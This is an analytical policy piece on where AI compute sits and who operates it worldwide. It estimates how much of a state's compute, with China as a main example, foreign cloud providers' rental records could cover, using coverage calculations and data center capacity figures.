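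Announced data center capacity is a long way from being in operation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that South Korea had no major publicly known AI data center in operation in June 2026. It also found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Five EU gigafactories would improve on that considerably. If their 500,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200, they would provide 1.25 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than Colossus 2 has today.

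Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data center sites, but Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. The site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computing per watt. Comparing countries' data centers in gigawatts therefore overstates China's computing capacity.

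Alibaba has about 213,000 H20s at Zhangbei, near Beijing, according to Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data. Each H20 has roughly 15% of an H100's computing power, so the site has about 32,000 H100-equivalents, less than Horinger.

No foreign cloud provider has rental records for Horinger or Zhangbei. Epoch AI studied satellite images of Horinger and found blurred cooling fans and parked cars, which indicated that a building was in use. It combined these signs with reports about the chips and how full the racks were. Other governments could use the same method to estimate a site's capacity.

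### Three meanings of "sovereign"

A government may call a data center sovereign because it is on national soil or because a national company owns or operates it. Usually only the choice of operator determines who keeps the rental records, because the operator assigns chips to customers.

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) breaks the idea down slightly differently, into how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country the data centers' owners come from, and which country the chip vendors come from. Its census covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. It found AI chips in 132 of 225 cloud regions (groups of large connected data centers), spread over 33 countries (ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*). American companies ran 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies only six, according to The Decoder's *African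 and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. American and Chinese companies therefore ran 95% of the regions with AI chips, even though those regions were in 33 countries.

A large cloud provider often owns and operates the same chips, but some of the new projects split the two roles:

| Site | On national soil | Nationally owned | Nationally operated | Government with most power over the operator |
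|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's cluster in Johor | Yes | No | No | United States |
| Stargate UAE | Yes | Yes | No | United States |
| Indosat's cluster in Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indonesia |
| Horinger | Yes | Yes | Yes | China |

OpenAI and Oracle could keep the records of who uses Stargate UAE, even if the data center is a source of national pride in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati government, as host, could also demand those records. In Indonesia, Indosat owns and operates the chips in its cluster but rents them to INF Tech, a Chinese customer. A state that builds its own data centers may therefore host foreign customers, and other states would then want records from its companies.

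Microsoft France said under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data stored in France would be safe from US authorities, even in a cloud it markets as sovereign, according to *Sovereign Compute*. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that sovereign products from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI can increase domestic control but often shift a country's dependence rather than end it. However, American companies don't always operate the clouds that use their software. The French companies Orange and Capgemini run Bleu, a cloud built on Microsoft's software, so they would have the customer records.

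Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, give the best estimate of how often foreign companies operate a country's data centers. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and recorded who operated each one. Weighted by investment, American companies operated 48% of all the projects and 56% of those that reportedly involved AI. Domestic companies operated only 11%.

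Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the domestic share could be as high as 47%. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before companies and governments announced most of the new sites in the first table. The American operators they counted include Equinix, which mostly offers colocation and may not know how many AI chips its customers have. American companies therefore probably hold detailed rental records for less than 48% of the investment.

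Companies in the AI supply chain well beyond data centers can also be based in one country and operate in another. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain, only one of which has operations in Switzerland. Four positions have operations in Vietnam, but Vietnamese companies are linked to only one position. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its operations gives a government control by itself.

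### How much of a state's compute would the records cover?

Coverage can be calculated as:

coverage = compute rented from foreign providers ÷ all compute the state's companies can use

Unlike the cross-border share, coverage includes chips on the state's own soil if a foreign provider rents them out.

Suppose companies in state F can use 80,000 H100-equivalents. They rent 30,000 abroad and 30,000 at home from American clouds, and use another 20,000 from a national operator. State F then builds a site with 200,000 more for its own companies. The example assumes that the earlier rentals continue and that every foreign provider reports:

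| Situation | From foreign providers | From national operators | Cross-border share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the buildout | 60,000 | 20,000 | 38% | 75% |
| After, if a national company runs the site | 60,000 | 220,000 | 11% | 21% |
| After, if foreign companies run 56% of it | 172,000 | 108,000 | 11% | 61% |
| After, if a foreign company runs all of it | 260,000 | 20,000 | 11% | 93% |

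The 56% comes from Richardson and colleagues' figure for AI projects. The cross-border share falls equally in all three cases, yet coverage can fall to 21% or rise to 93%. Looking only at the cross-border share could lead someone to wrongly conclude that the records had become nearly useless.

The example overstates the compute available to the Gulf, because the Emirates has agreed to reserve its Abu Dhabi campus for American hyperscalers and other approved clouds. If an American lab uses the chips, they should count as American compute, not as compute available to Emirati companies.

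For China, ChinaTalk's estimates come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home and 1 million abroad. Rentals could fall under the new US rule, and China could also import more chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approval for large-scale imports, according to Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* Since an H200 is as fast as an H100, these would add 600,000 H100-equivalents. A halving of rentals is an invented assumption:

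| Situation | In use inside China | Rented from foreign providers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.8 million | 1.0 million | 36% |
| China imports the H200s | 2.4 million | 1.0 million | 29% |
| Rentals fall by half | 1.8 million | 0.5 million | 22% |
| Both | 2.4 million | 0.5 million | 17% |

All four percentages are upper limits. They are calculated as if every Chinese cluster abroad were rented, although Chinese companies built some themselves, and as if neoclouds in Southeast Asia would report as fully as Oracle. If the missing half of the rentals had moved to providers that don't report, Chinese companies would still have all their compute, but the records would cover less of it.

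Richardson and colleagues did a similar calculation for the world. They took an estimate that 54% of computing capacity is in the United States and added 48% of the remaining 46% for American operators abroad, so the US government might have a legal claim over 76%. Newer figures for AI compute put 72% in the United States and 10% in China, with American companies operating 56% of the rest. That gives a total of 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%. American companies use much of this compute themselves, so the share with foreign customers is far smaller.

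### What pulls each way

US limits on rentals push Chinese companies toward domestic chips. In Southeast Asia, US limits on advanced chips could instead push companies toward renting from American providers. Several countries there now face tighter limits (CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026)), but American companies are exempt from part of them, so a Malaysian startup may find it easier to rent from Oracle than from a local neocloud still waiting for a license.

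China's shortage of chips will make its companies want to rent compute abroad for years, whether or not the rental limits let them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Beijing makes the shortage worse when it holds up H200 imports to protect its own chipmakers.

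Subsidies draw compute to national data centers, but they may do so less than governments hope. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, which is more than doubling its electricity price would cost. Most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere, so a subsidy has to be very large to change a company's choice of country. Germany, which has the longest timelines, came last in their ranking. A German company that needs chips this year will probably rent them from someone who already has them, and may have signed a multi-year contract by the time a national site opens.

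Large clouds seem to have a smaller price advantage than their size suggests. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modeled trade in AI compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%. Modest problems with regulation, financing or trust are enough to cancel the benefit of cheap power, which helps established clouds because customers already trust them. The small cost difference also means that a wealthy government that cared more about control than price could build data centers at home for a fairly small extra cost.

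### Where the records would stay informative

Foreign providers' records would be most complete for the many countries without large AI data centers, because companies there have to rent almost all their AI compute beyond a few university or company servers. The totals would be small, but a sudden rental of 20,000 chips would be easy to notice.

The records would also remain useful for states where foreign companies operate the new data centers, which may include India and several European countries. Their usefulness for South Korea or Japan depends on whether foreign companies such as Amazon or local ones such as SoftBank run most of the new capacity. If local companies do, other governments would learn more from an inventory of the chips.

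The records would cover a minority of the AI compute China uses, and probably a shrinking one. That minority still matters because it includes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can't easily buy, often in large clusters suited to training. A new 50,000-chip rental in Malaysia would appear in the provider's records but not in satellite images of Horinger.

For the United States, foreign providers' records would reveal almost nothing, with or without a buildout. American developers rent a lot of compute, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. But they rent it mainly from other American companies, and even Stargate UAE will have American operators. A check that used only foreign providers' records would therefore work worst for the United States, which has about 72% of the world's AI compute.
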